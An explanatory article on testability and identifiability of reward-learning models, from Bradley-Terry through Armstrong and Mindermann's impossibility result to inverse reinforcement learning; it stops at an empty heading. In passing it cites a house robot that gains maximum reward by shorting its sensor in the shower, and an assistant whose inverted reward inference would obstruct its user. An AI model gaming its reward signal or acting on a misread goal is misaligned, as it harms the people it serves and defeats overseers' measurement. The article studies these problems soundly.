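# Falsifiability of reward-learning models with free parameters

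## What it takes to test a model of someone's rewards

A reward-learning model explains the choices of a person, an animal or a machine by assuming that the chooser puts a value on each option and acts on those values in some regular way. Economists fit such models to gambles and purchases, psychologists to learning experiments, and AI developers to people's judgements of which of two chatbot answers is better. The analyst observes only the choices and infers the values from them, usually while adjusting several other quantities. A model with enough adjustable quantities will match almost any record of choices, in which case a close match is no evidence that the chooser has the values in the model.

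### One everyday choice

Suppose a canteen serves two of its ten dishes each day. An employee who always eats there takes the curry on 73% of the days when the alternative is soup. A *reward function* gives each dish a number for how much she wants it, for example 2 for curry, 1 for soup and 0 for salad. To predict her choices, the model also needs a *decision rule* (called a "planner" or "behavioural model" in some papers), which turns rewards into choices. She might always take the dish with the higher reward, or she might take it more often the larger the difference in reward. Together, the reward function and decision rule determine a *policy*, which gives the probability that she takes each dish from every possible pair.

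A *free parameter* is any quantity or function in the model that the analyst sets to fit the data. The ten rewards are free parameters here, and the analyst could add others. She might subtract a *penalty term* from a dish's reward because the diner has to queue at the far counter or depart from her usual order. She might also add an *indifference threshold*, the smallest difference in reward that decides a choice. When the difference is below the threshold, the model permits either dish, so raising the threshold lets the model accommodate more choices.

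Three questions about such a model need separate answers. The first is whether it is *falsifiable*, meaning that it rules out at least one pattern of choices the person could have shown. The second is whether its reward function is *identifiable*, meaning that unlimited data of this kind would determine the rewards, uniquely or up to changes that do not matter. The third is whether the fitted model predicts choices that were not used to fit it. A good answer to one question is easily mistaken for a good answer to the others. The Bradley-Terry model, which is simple enough to work through by hand, shows how the answers can differ.

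### The Bradley-Terry model and its restrictions

In this model the probability that she takes A rather than B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = reward of A − reward of B

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns a difference of 0 into a probability of one half and large differences into near certainty. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model to Zermelo's 1928 work on chess; Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Economists and psychologists also know the underlying idea as the Luce-Shepard choice rule, according to *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022).

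Suppose the reward for curry is 1 higher than for soup, and the reward for soup is 1 higher than for salad. The model then gives a probability of 0.731 that the person chooses curry over soup, and the same probability for soup over salad. The reward for curry must be 2 higher than for salad, so the model has to predict 0.881 for curry over salad, and the analyst has nothing left to adjust. If the person chooses curry over salad on only 60% of the days, that is evidence against the model.

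The same restriction is simpler in odds. If the odds are 2.72 to 1 for A over B and 2.72 to 1 for B over C, the odds for A over C must be their product, 7.39 to 1. The employee who takes curry over salad 60% of the time has odds of only 1.5 to 1. Hamilton and colleagues retell a derivation by the statistician I. J. Good, who started from this multiplication rule and arrived at the Bradley-Terry model, so the model places no other restriction on pairwise choices. The rule is stricter than ordinary consistency. The employee violates it even though she ranks curry above soup and soup above salad, without any cycle.

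The strength of the evidence from the 0.60 depends on how many days it is based on. In a working year of 225 days, each pair of dishes comes up about five times. Three curries in five is weak evidence, because even if the true probability were 0.881, she would take curry three times or fewer in about one year out of nine. Sixty in a hundred, by contrast, would be more than eight standard errors below the prediction, taking the two figures of 0.731 as exact.

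Ten dishes make 45 pairs and so 45 probabilities. The rewards supply only nine free numbers, since adding the same amount to all ten leaves every difference unchanged. That leaves 45 − 9 = 36 restrictions. For K options, Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, count K − 1 dimensions for the rewards and (K − 1)(K − 2)/2 for departures from them. They work with real-valued comparisons, but the same algebra applies to log-odds. Each restriction requires the log-odds to sum to zero around a triangle of three options. Ten dishes form 120 triangles, and if the sum is zero around the 36 that include curry, it is also zero around the other 84.

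All this assumes that every pair of options is offered. If the canteen served curry every day with one of the other nine dishes, the analyst would have nine probabilities and nine reward differences to fit them with, so the same model could fit any choices. Makur and Singh (2024) built a formal test of the model in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, and they note that no test can check the model on pairs nobody has compared. They prove that when all pairs are compared, the smallest departure from the model that a test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk), for n options and k comparisons per pair.

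Real data sometimes pass the test. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), a statistical software manual, fits the model to citations among four statistics journals, where a journal "wins" when another cites it. *Biometrika* beat the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* by 498 citations to 320, and the latter lost to Series B of the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* by 142 to 325. Multiplying these odds predicts that *Biometrika* would win 40% of the citations between it and Series B, and it won 44%. The full data set has six pairs of journals and the model has three free differences, which leaves three restrictions to test. The residual deviance (a measure of misfit, zero for a perfect fit) is 4.29. If the model were true, chance would produce a deviance at least that large about 23% of the time. This figure is only a guide because, as the manual notes, citations within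 one paper are hardly independent.

### How added terms use up the restrictions

A model can gain a free parameter and still be testable. The same manual analyses seven baseball teams that play each other home and away, which gives 42 probabilities. The plain model ignores home advantage and describes these probabilities with six differences in ability, which leaves 36 restrictions. Adding one home-advantage term, shared by all teams, lowers the residual deviance from 44.1 to 38.6 and leaves 35 restrictions, so the model fits noticeably better and is almost as easy to refute.

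The analyst could now give every pair of dishes its own adjustable term, added to the reward difference inside the logistic function. To fit the awkward 60%, the analyst keeps the reward gap of 2 between curry and salad and sets that pair's term to −1.59, which lowers the predicted probability to 0.60. The same method fits any data, because each pair's term can be set to the log-odds she actually showed minus the reward gap. All 36 restrictions therefore disappear. The rewards also lose their meaning, because the method works equally well if the analyst starts with rewards of 0 for curry and 2 for salad, or with random numbers.

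Research models also use terms of this kind. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes models of human preference that score pairs of chatbot answers instead of single answers. These models can therefore represent cyclic preferences, which a single score per answer rules out.

The effect of a penalty term depends on what it varies with. A separate penalty for each dish removes no restriction, since reward minus penalty is still one number per dish. A penalty that can differ for each pair removes the same restrictions as the pair terms. If an indifference threshold exceeds the largest reward gap, the model permits every choice.

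### Falsifiability without identifiability, and the reverse

The economist Tjalling Koopmans and the statistician Olav Reiersøl gave the general definition. For Koopmans and Reiersol (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, a model is a set of structures, and each structure is one complete account of how unobserved quantities generate the observed ones. Two structures are equivalent if they generate the same distribution of observations. A specification is a further assumption that narrows the model down. It is *observationally restrictive* if the distributions still possible under it form a proper subset of those the wider model allows, that is, if it excludes at least one of them. Take as the wider model every possible set of 45 probabilities. The Bradley-Terry assumption is restrictive, because it excludes the set with 0.731, 0.731 and 0.60. The Bradley-Terry assumption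 with pair terms excludes nothing. (Koopmans and Reiersol add a technical proviso: the excluded cases must not lie arbitrarily close to permitted ones everywhere. A theory that all reward differences are rational numbers is restrictive on paper, and no data could test it.)

A quantity is identifiable if equivalent structures all give it the same value, and this can fail even when the model is testable. If each dish has both a reward and a penalty, the 36 restrictions still hold, but we cannot tell from any number of lunches whether she dislikes the salad or the queue for it. A model with only two dishes has the opposite problem. It has one probability and one reward difference, and any frequency strictly between 0 and 1 corresponds to exactly one difference (60% gives 0.405), so the reward difference is identifiable but nothing she does can refute the model.

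*How to assess a model's testability and identifiability* (2000) shows how to check both properties by calculation. Both depend on the rank of the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the predictions with respect to the parameters. This rank is the number of independent directions in which the predictions can move as the parameters vary. A model is testable if the rank is smaller than the number of observable quantities, and identifiable if the rank equals the number of parameters. In the table, one dish's reward and penalty are fixed at zero by convention.

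| Model | Probabilities | Free parameters | Rank | Falsifiable | Rewards identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten dishes, rewards only | 45 | 9 | 9 | yes | yes |
| Ten dishes, reward and penalty for each | 45 | 18 | 9 | yes | no |
| Two dishes, rewards only | 1 | 1 | 1 | no | yes |
| Ten dishes, a term for each pair | 45 | 54 | 45 | no | no |

A model can be testable even when it has more free parameters than probabilities. For example, a model of three dishes, each with a reward and a penalty, has four free parameters and three probabilities, but its rank is only 2, which leaves one restriction to test. The paper calls verdicts from the rank presumptive and recommends further analysis before treating them as final.

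An analyst who wants identifiable rewards can always assume that the penalties are zero. This assumption doesn't restrict what can be observed, so data cannot refute it. Koopmans and Reiersol argued that a model's specification should rest on prior knowledge and perhaps simplicity, never on the wish to identify the quantity a researcher cares about.

### What a failed prediction refutes

Suppose the 60% comes from hundreds of days of data and the model has no pair terms. Then something behind the prediction is wrong, but it may not be the Bradley-Terry rule. The prediction also assumed that her tastes held steady over the period, that one day's lunch did not affect the next, and that the cook made the same curry throughout. These are *auxiliary assumptions*, which a theory needs to make predictions but which are not part of the theory itself. Robinson, Williams and colleagues, in *A case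 study on the challenges of theory testing in psychology*, illustrate this with the theory that coffee makes people alert. If people do worse at some game after coffee, a defender can reply that the game is a poor measure of alertness because coffee makes some players jittery. Philosophers of science call such assumptions a protective belt around the theory.

Pooling several people's choices adds an auxiliary assumption that can greatly affect the test. Suppose one colleague ranks curry over soup over salad, another ranks soup over salad over curry, and a third ranks salad over curry over soup. Each ranking is consistent, but when they are pooled, two thirds of the colleagues prefer curry to soup, two thirds soup to salad, and two thirds salad to curry. No reward function can produce that cycle. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) uses a similar example to show why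 comparisons collected from many people can break the Bradley-Terry model even when each person's preferences are transitive. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that cycles can also arise within one person, when different attributes dominate different comparisons. An analyst can tell which has happened from data that record who made each choice, but not from the pooled data alone.

An auxiliary assumption does no harm if the analyst can test it separately, for instance by comparing the employee's first year with her second. But if the analyst can revise it every time the model fails, it acts as an extra free parameter that isn't included in the parameter count.

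### How much a good fit is worth

Roberts and Pashler made the standard argument on this point in psychology in *How persuasive is a good fit* (2000). They observed that quantitative theories with free parameters often gain acceptance by fitting data closely, and called this a mistake. A good fit alone does not show which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule out those results, or whether anyone had reason to expect them.

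The canteen example includes a case of each. With pair terms, the model was certain to fit perfectly, whatever lunches were chosen. Without them, a good fit after one year means little, because five days of data per pair would also be consistent with many policies the model rules out. A theory that rules out only cycles is falsifiable, but if hardly anyone's lunch choices form cycles, it was likely to succeed anyway. Roberts and Pashler recommend working out what the theory rules out, checking how firmly the results agree with those limits, and asking whether plausible alternative results would have contradicted it.

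Roberts and Pashler also made the historical claim that no theory supported mainly by good fits seemed to have led to demonstrable progress. Rodgers and Rowe answered with six supposed counterexamples, three of them from outside psychology, including Kepler's work. In their *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler accepted those three as good science but not as counterexamples, because it was clear how each theory constrained the outcomes and the data might plausibly have contradicted it. This narrows their claim considerably. They object to fits that could not plausibly have failed, and a close fit is still respectable evidence when the data could have gone otherwise.

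The practice they criticised continues. Bonifay, Cai and colleagues discuss the "p-factor", a proposed general factor behind all mental disorders. Hundreds of studies support it, mostly by showing that a bifactor model, which combines one general factor with several specific ones, fits the data well. That model can also fit widely dissimilar and even implausible data, so the researchers attribute its good fit to the statistics rather than the theory. Economists have since developed a measure of this sort of flexibility, called restrictiveness, which scores how badly a model fits randomly drawn hypothetical data.

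### Testing on held-out data

Machine learning researchers usually guard against *overfitting* by fitting a model to one part of the data and scoring its predictions on the rest, the held-out data. A model overfits when it fits accidents of the sample and so predicts new choices worse than the ones it was fitted to. With one year of canteen data, the pair-term model overfits badly. If the employee happened to choose curry over salad five times out of five, the model predicts that she always will.

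A rough calculation shows that a false model can predict held-out data better than a more flexible one. Suppose the true probabilities are all near one half and each pair has come up five times. The pair-term model repeats the observed frequencies, so its average squared error is about 0.05. The Bradley-Terry model fits nine numbers instead of 45, which reduces the sampling error to about 0.01, but its total error also includes the square of its systematic error. It therefore predicts better as long as it is typically wrong by less than 0.2, which is a large error for a probability. This fits the view in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, that Bradley-Terry is a local approximation and not a claim that human values are literally scalar.

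With 500 comparisons per pair, the Bradley-Terry model now predicts better only if its typical error is below 0.02. Otherwise the pair-term model does, although no data could ever have refuted it. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) note more generally in *How Flexible is that Functional Form* that cross-validation, which repeats the held-out test with different parts of the data left out, tends to favour more flexible models as data sets grow.

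How well the test separates the two models depends largely on which days the analyst holds out. If the analyst holds out a random fifth of them, the data used to fit both models still includes every pair. If the analyst holds out every day with curry and salad, the pair-term model has no data for setting that pair's term and so makes no prediction, while the Bradley-Terry model still predicts 0.881.

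No way of splitting the data into fitted and held-out days helps with identifiability. A model in which the employee dislikes salad and a model in which she dislikes the salad queue make identical predictions for every held-out day. Their predictions would differ only if the canteen moved the salad to another counter. To check identifiability, modellers use parameter recovery, in which they simulate choices from known parameters and see whether the fitting procedure returns them.

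## Reward and decision rule both free

In the canteen model, the analyst could adjust the rewards and a few extra terms, but the logistic decision rule stayed fixed. People don't choose by a known formula. They procrastinate, forget things and misjudge odds, often in systematic ways, so an analyst may want to learn the decision rule from their behaviour too. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that if the analyst leaves both the reward function and the decision rule completely open, behaviour places no restriction on the reward function. They also argued that a preference for simple explanations does not solve the problem.

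### Every reward function fits every policy

In this setting, a person moves through a series of situations and takes one of several actions in each. The reward function R takes values between −1 and 1, and the deterministic policy π assigns one action to each situation. The decision rule p maps every possible reward function to a policy, so it contains all her good judgement and all her biases. The pair (p, R) is *compatible* with π if p(R) = π, that is, if applying the rule to those rewards produces exactly what she does.

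Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some decision rule p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the rule that returns π for every reward function.

Observed choices do little to identify the reward function when the decision rule is also free. Suppose the canteen offers cake and fruit for dessert, and the employee prefers cake, prefers fruit or does not care. A decision rule assigns a dessert to each of these three reward functions, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible rules and 24 pairs of reward function and rule. If she takes the cake, half the pairs are ruled out, but the remaining 12 include four for each reward function, the same proportions as before she chose.

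### Four explanations of a daily slice of cake

Suppose she takes cake every day. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs that an analyst can construct for any policy. The table applies them to the cake. It also includes a more ordinary explanation, in which she enjoys cake (0.4) but cares more about its later effect on her health (−0.6), and her decision rule counts later effects at half their value.

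| Decision rule | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: take the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | cake |
| Anti-greedy: take the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | cake |
| Indifferent: take cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | cake |
| Short-sighted: count later effects at half value | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 | 0 | cake, since 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 |

An assistant meant to help her should act differently in each case. The assistant should bring her cake if the greedy explanation is right, and hide the cake if the anti-greedy one is right. If she follows the indifferent rule and her rewards are all zero, nothing the assistant does matters to her. If she is short-sighted, she might be grateful for help choosing fruit.

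The choice of decision rule also matters when every candidate is sensible. Steinhardt and Evans simulated inferences about Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last possible day. In one model, she chooses optimally apart from random noise. After she had waited six days, this model assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. A second model allowed for the possibility that she also overweights the near future, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

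### Complete knowledge of the policy

Armstrong and Mindermann make the generous assumption that the observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly. The observer can therefore already predict everything the agent will do, and would learn nothing from further observation.

Moving the salad to another counter could reveal whether the employee disliked the salad or the queue, but only because the decision rule was fixed. A free decision rule can reproduce her complete policy, including what she would do with the salad at every counter, from any set of rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann contrast this with two milder ambiguities. One is the scale of the rewards, which doesn't matter because multiplying them all by a positive number doesn't change which choices are best. The other can be resolved by watching an optimal agent in enough different environments, but uncertainty about the decision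 rule may remain however many environments the observer sees.

She also cannot settle the matter by saying she would rather eat less cake, because saying so is another action in her policy, and the indifferent rule reproduces it along with her other actions.

### How badly an assistant could do

*Regret* measures the cost of acting on the wrong reward function. It is the total reward that the best policy would have earned, by the person's true reward function, minus what the assistant's policy earned. Armstrong and Mindermann take a bound on it from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, who studied agents with unreliable reward signals. One of their examples is a house robot that receives maximum reward for standing in the shower because the water has short-circuited its sensor. If every reward function is possible, then for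 any policy the assistant follows:

worst-case regret of that policy ≥ ½ × the largest regret any policy could have under any reward function

The proof pairs each reward function with its mirror image. Suppose the assistant picks the employee's dessert for ten days. In one case cake is worth 1 to her and fruit 0, and in the mirror case the values are swapped. If the assistant serves cake on x days, it earns x in the first case and 10 − x in the second, while the best policy earns 10 in either. The regrets are therefore 10 − x and x, which add up to 10, so one of them is at least 5, half the maximum. The assistant can't tell from her past choices which case it is in, since each has a decision rule under which she takes cake every day. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a similar result for the share of attainable value that a policy loses. In its two-state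 example, the assistant can do no better than alternate between the states and lose half.

These are worst-case bounds, so they apply only as long as the mirror image counts as possible. An assistant that thought the mirror image a thousand times less likely than the obvious reading would serve cake every day and expect a regret of about 0.01. But it cannot learn those odds from her behaviour. Everitt and colleagues did not find their theorem surprising, because allowing every kind of corruption leaves effectively no connection between observed and true reward. In the published NIPS reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), one reviewer thought this part of the paper added little to Everitt's theorem and advised emphasising simplicity.

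### Whether simplicity selects the intended pair

Preferring simple hypotheses usually eliminates results of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that this preference does not exclude the indifferent rule, even though the rule seems to be just a long list of actions. They measured simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object.

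A program that produces the simplest pair compatible with her policy needs only a short extension to produce the policy itself, because the extension just applies the rule to the rewards. Another short extension produces any of the degenerate pairs from the policy. The greedy pair, for instance, needs a reward function that assigns 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, which takes a single comparison. Each degenerate pair is therefore longer than the simplest compatible pair by at most some constant c, the combined length of the two extensions.

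A similar argument applies to the opposite reward function. If we take the pair an analyst would consider right, reverse the sign of every reward, and change the decision rule so that it first reverses the signs back, the new pair produces the same behaviour. Its complexity is within c of the original's.

The argument requires c to be small, and its size depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the program "0" stands for the intended pair and all other pairs need enormous programs. The complexities measured in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which the operations above have complexity at most c, for a c that seems intuitively low. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable, and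 they describe the two claims as "semi-formal". One reviewer of the submitted version objected that the results meant little without an upper limit on a constant of this kind, and the published paper still relies on intuition to judge its size.

A small c can also matter more than "comparable complexity" suggests. The usual simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit of program, so ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. For the mirror image, though, the difference in length could be close to zero, because "take the minimum" is no longer than "take the maximum", and −1 is barely longer than 1.

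Armstrong and Mindermann also consider complexity measures that count running time as well as length. The indifferent pair still has low complexity on these measures, because running it takes no longer than running the policy. Limiting only the complexity of the rewards doesn't exclude it either, because its rewards are all zero. Requiring the reward and the decision rule to be about equally complex would exclude the three standard degenerate pairs, but the analyst could get around this by using one of them in some situations and another in the rest.

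They only conjecture their remaining claim, that the intended pair is considerably more complex than the simplest one. They point out that the intended pair would have to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of someone's real preferences needs such details, whereas the greedy pair does not, because it implies that she never makes a mistake. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and people sometimes reverse their own. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour without finding one.

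These arguments make it plausible that the intended pair is complicated, but the conjecture requires it to be more complicated than the shortest program for her behaviour. If her brain contains something like a wish to be healthy and a short-sighted way of deciding, that program might include both. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the intended pair, because they would have to contain the program too. Nobody knows whether minds divide up this way. The mirror image is a more serious problem, because it does not depend on the conjecture and gives the assistant the worst possible goal.

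### Prediction and recovery in an experiment

Every compatible pair of reward function and decision rule makes the same prediction for every situation, so no choice she could make would favor one over another. A single pair is easy to refute because it predicts exactly one policy. But the unrestricted family of pairs, like the model with an extra term for every pair of dishes, excludes no policy and does not identify the rewards.

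Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested what this means in practice by simulating twelve kinds of demonstrator moving around 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarding or punishing squares. Some planned optimally, while others were short-sighted, tempted by nearby rewards, overconfident or underconfident, and each kind had a version that chose with random noise. The researchers trained a neural network to act as the decision rule and inferred the rewards by working backwards through it. They then planned optimally with the inferred rewards and measured how much of the maximum true reward this earned. They also tested how well each method predicted the demonstrator's actions when the walls moved but the rewards stayed the same.

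| Method | True reward earned, average of 12 demonstrators | True reward earned, optimal demonstrator | Actions predicted, optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume an optimal demonstrator | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Assume a noisily rational demonstrator | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learn the rule from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learn rule and rewards together, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
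| Learn rule and rewards together, no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Use an exact planner, not a network | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

For the optimal demonstrator, the method that predicted actions best recovered almost none of the rewards, while the method that predicted them worst recovered nearly all of them. Accuracy is an imperfect measure here because several actions are often equally good. Even so, an analyst who chose between these methods by how well they predicted held-out actions would have picked the one whose inferred rewards were useless. That method earned 2.6% for each of the twelve demonstrators, which suggests that its inferred rewards depended little on the demonstrators' behavior.

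On average, learning the decision rule did better than assuming a wrong one. Shah and colleagues nevertheless concluded that inaccurate neural-network planning lost far more than learning the rule gained, citing the 98.1% that the exact planner achieved with the optimal demonstrator. The averages make this less clear, since the exact planner recovered under 10% with two of the noisy demonstrators. No people took part in the experiment, so it doesn't show how close to optimal real people are.

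Steinhardt and Evans give a simpler example of why accuracy is a poor guide. Someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring work predicts 99% of her actions correctly. A model that identifies her goal but is slightly wrong about how she pursues it could easily score lower.

### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about someone's rewards or decision rule that observation alone cannot establish. They note that people constantly judge what others want and what mistakes others make, and that these judgments often agree. Since the theorem also applies to human observers, they infer that people must share such assumptions.

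The methods that worked for Shah and colleagues all relied on assumptions. Those that learned the decision rule assumed that a demonstrator decides in the same way in similar tasks. This alone is not enough, because someone who always maximises R behaves exactly like someone who always minimises −R. The researchers therefore also assumed either that the demonstrator is close to optimal or that the rewards in some tasks are known. With known rewards, the network learned the decision rule from 7,000 such tasks and then inferred the rewards in another 1,000.

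If the rewards are known in some tasks, the analyst can learn the decision rule from half of those tasks and test its predictions on the other half. Behaviour alone can't test the assumption that a person is close to optimal when the rewards are free, because any behaviour is optimal for some rewards. Support for that assumption has to come from other knowledge about people.

In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) considered how many such assumptions a learning system would need. In his optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples, such as a case of anchoring marked as a bias, are enough for the system to make sense of psychology papers and fiction, which contain far more information about preferences. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few labels to separate them. He thinks anchoring, for example, is formally very close to a matter of taste.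 More text wouldn't help in that case, because a system with no idea of what a preference is can treat a psychology paper only as something a person wrote.

Sammy Martin suggested in a comment on Armstrong's post that a system could compare what people do with what they approve of. People discount the future more in their actions than in their stated preferences, so differences between the two might expose biases. Martin accepted that the system would still need some labels, though perhaps far fewer. The comparison also depends on a normative assumption, since someone has to decide that the employee's approval of fruit reflects her wishes better than her daily cake does.

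### Evidence from inside the agent

The theorem concerns an observer who knows only an agent's behaviour, meaning the full map from its inputs to its outputs. *Learning human preferences: black-box, white-box, and structured white-box access* calls this black-box knowledge. Two agents with the same map can work differently inside.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with poker. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, and Bob has been betting confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, and his confidence has convinced her that he will win. The two reward functions are exact opposites but lead to the same action. If we could read the program she was running, we could see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from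 Bob's behaviour.

That works only if the part of the program labelled as a card estimate really is an estimate. Nothing in a brain has a label, so the observer would have to decide which activity counts as an estimate and which as a wish. The evidence could still narrow the possibilities, because some decision rules that fit the behaviour won't fit the mechanism.

Once the decision rule is known, irrational behaviour can be more informative than rational behaviour. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole regardless of where the larger reward is, so her movements do not reveal which reward she prefers. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals her preference.

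*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites Armstrong and Mindermann's result as a limit on inferring rewards from demonstrations, and recommends interactive feedback partly for that reason. But feedback is also behaviour, and it would be equally uninformative if the decision rule were completely free. RLHF methods avoid this by assuming a particular rule. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues ran studies to test whether people's expressed preferences can be brought closer to the rule an algorithm assumes. Where this works, the rule describes people's answers better, but the inferred rewards may still not be what they want.

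### Does everything maximise some utility function?

A familiar objection to explaining behaviour by rewards, or utility in economics, is that any behaviour maximises something. The greedy pair shows that this is true, because any policy maximises a reward function that assigns 1 to whatever the policy does. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* gives the example of an agent that presses one button, and switches to another whenever an outsider presses a third. Even though we know the agent's whole program, we can describe it either as wanting the first button pressed and malfunctioning when the outsider interferes, or as wanting to press whichever button the outsider last selected.

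If rewards can depend on every detail of the situation, the objection is correct, and "she maximises her utility" is compatible with any choice. The claim becomes testable when the analyst restricts the rewards. Suppose each of the ten canteen dishes has one fixed reward, no two rewards are equal, and the employee always takes the dish with the higher reward. There are about 35 trillion possible patterns of choice across the 45 pairs of dishes, but only 3.6 million of them, about one in ten million, match a ranking of the dishes and so fit the restricted claim. If each dish's reward can change with the dish it is paired with, every pattern fits again.

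Another reply is that attributing preferences has a purpose besides prediction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett treats things as having beliefs and desires in order to predict them. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* distinguishes this from attributing preferences to people in order to find out what they want and help them get it. This explains why someone might care about the difference between two pairs of reward and decision rule that predict the same behaviour. On this view, the objection still holds for testing, since predicting behaviour successfully would not show that the preferences were right.

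Brevity can also count in favor of a reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann remark that rewards usually describe a task much more briefly than a policy does. "She wants to reach the office and knows the roads" predicts a commuter's route on a day with roadworks, while a reward function that gives 1 for each turn she makes has to list all the turns. If the short description keeps predicting her route after the roads change, that is evidence for it, because she could have gone elsewhere. However, "she wants to stay away from the office and always does the opposite of what she wants" is about as short and predicts the same routes. An assistant that accepted the second description would try to keep her from getting to work.

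## Decision rule fixed, reward free

The impossibility result in the last section depends on an unknown decision rule. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the analyst avoids that result by assuming a decision rule in advance and inferring only the reward function. That alone doesn't make a model testable, because under the usual model of a noisy chooser, infinitely many reward functions fit whatever one person does in one environment.

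An *environment* consists of the states a person can be in, the actions open to her, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. Her *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward one step ahead counts for her relative to the same reward now.

### Rewards that make every policy optimal

The simplest decision rule is to maximise total discounted reward. Ng and Russell introduced the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour in 2000 and worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's condition. In every state, the person's usual action must earn at least as much as any other action, assuming she follows her usual policy afterwards. Each such comparison is a linear inequality in the rewards. If every state has the same reward, all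 policies earn the same total, so every inequality holds and every policy is optimal. Watching her in more environments therefore never rules out a constant reward.

Amin and Singh call this *representational* non-identifiability. They use the same term for the choice of scale and zero point, which never affects what an optimal agent does. *Experimental* non-identifiability applies to rewards that lead to the same behaviour in the environment the analyst observed but would lead to different behaviour in some other environment. An analyst who can design environments freely can eliminate the experimental kind with a few experiments. The representational kind always remains, so they require a method to recover the reward only when the true reward is not constant.

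Whether the model can fail also depends on whether the analyst allows constant rewards. Suppose the left door in the employee's building leads to the canteen and the right door to a café, and she always goes left. If she cares only about where she eats, the canteen is worth at least as much to her as the café. The company then swaps the two rooms, and she still goes left, so the café is worth at least as much as the canteen. Only a constant reward, with both rooms worth the same to her, fits both observations. If the analyst allows constant rewards, the model fits perfectly. Otherwise, the analyst has to conclude that the employee doesn't choose optimally or cares about something besides where she eats, such as which door she uses.

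### Reward plus entropy

People facing the same situation repeatedly often vary their choices, which an optimal agent has no reason to do. Many methods therefore assume an agent that maximises reward plus λ times the *entropy* of its policy. Entropy, −Σ π log π, measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices across actions, and λ sets the weight on entropy relative to reward.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out every reward function that fits such an agent. Let f(s,a) be the reward for action a in state s, and let V(s) be the most reward and entropy the agent can expect from state s onwards, with later steps discounted. Taking action a is then worth Q(s,a) = f(s,a) + γE[V(s′)], where s′ is the next state and E is the average over where the action might lead. The best policy is

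π(a|s) = e^((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ)

With two actions and λ = 1, this is the logistic rule from the canteen, with long-run values in place of immediate rewards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

Cao and colleagues prove that this formula works for any function V. For any choice of V, defining f by the formula makes Q(s,a) equal to λ log π(a|s) + V(s), and the rule above then returns exactly the policy the analyst observed.

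Counting parameters gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward function has nk numbers, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers because the action probabilities in each state add up to 1. The n missing numbers are the values V(s), one for each state.

Setting V to zero everywhere leaves f = λ log π, so each action's reward is the scaled logarithm of how often the person takes it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this a trivial estimator because it fits any behaviour perfectly. It fits any noisy agent, as the greedy pair fits any deterministic one. The model excludes only policies that give some action a probability of exactly zero. No finite record of behaviour could show that an action has zero probability, so in practice the model is compatible with anything we could observe.

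### What a second environment adds

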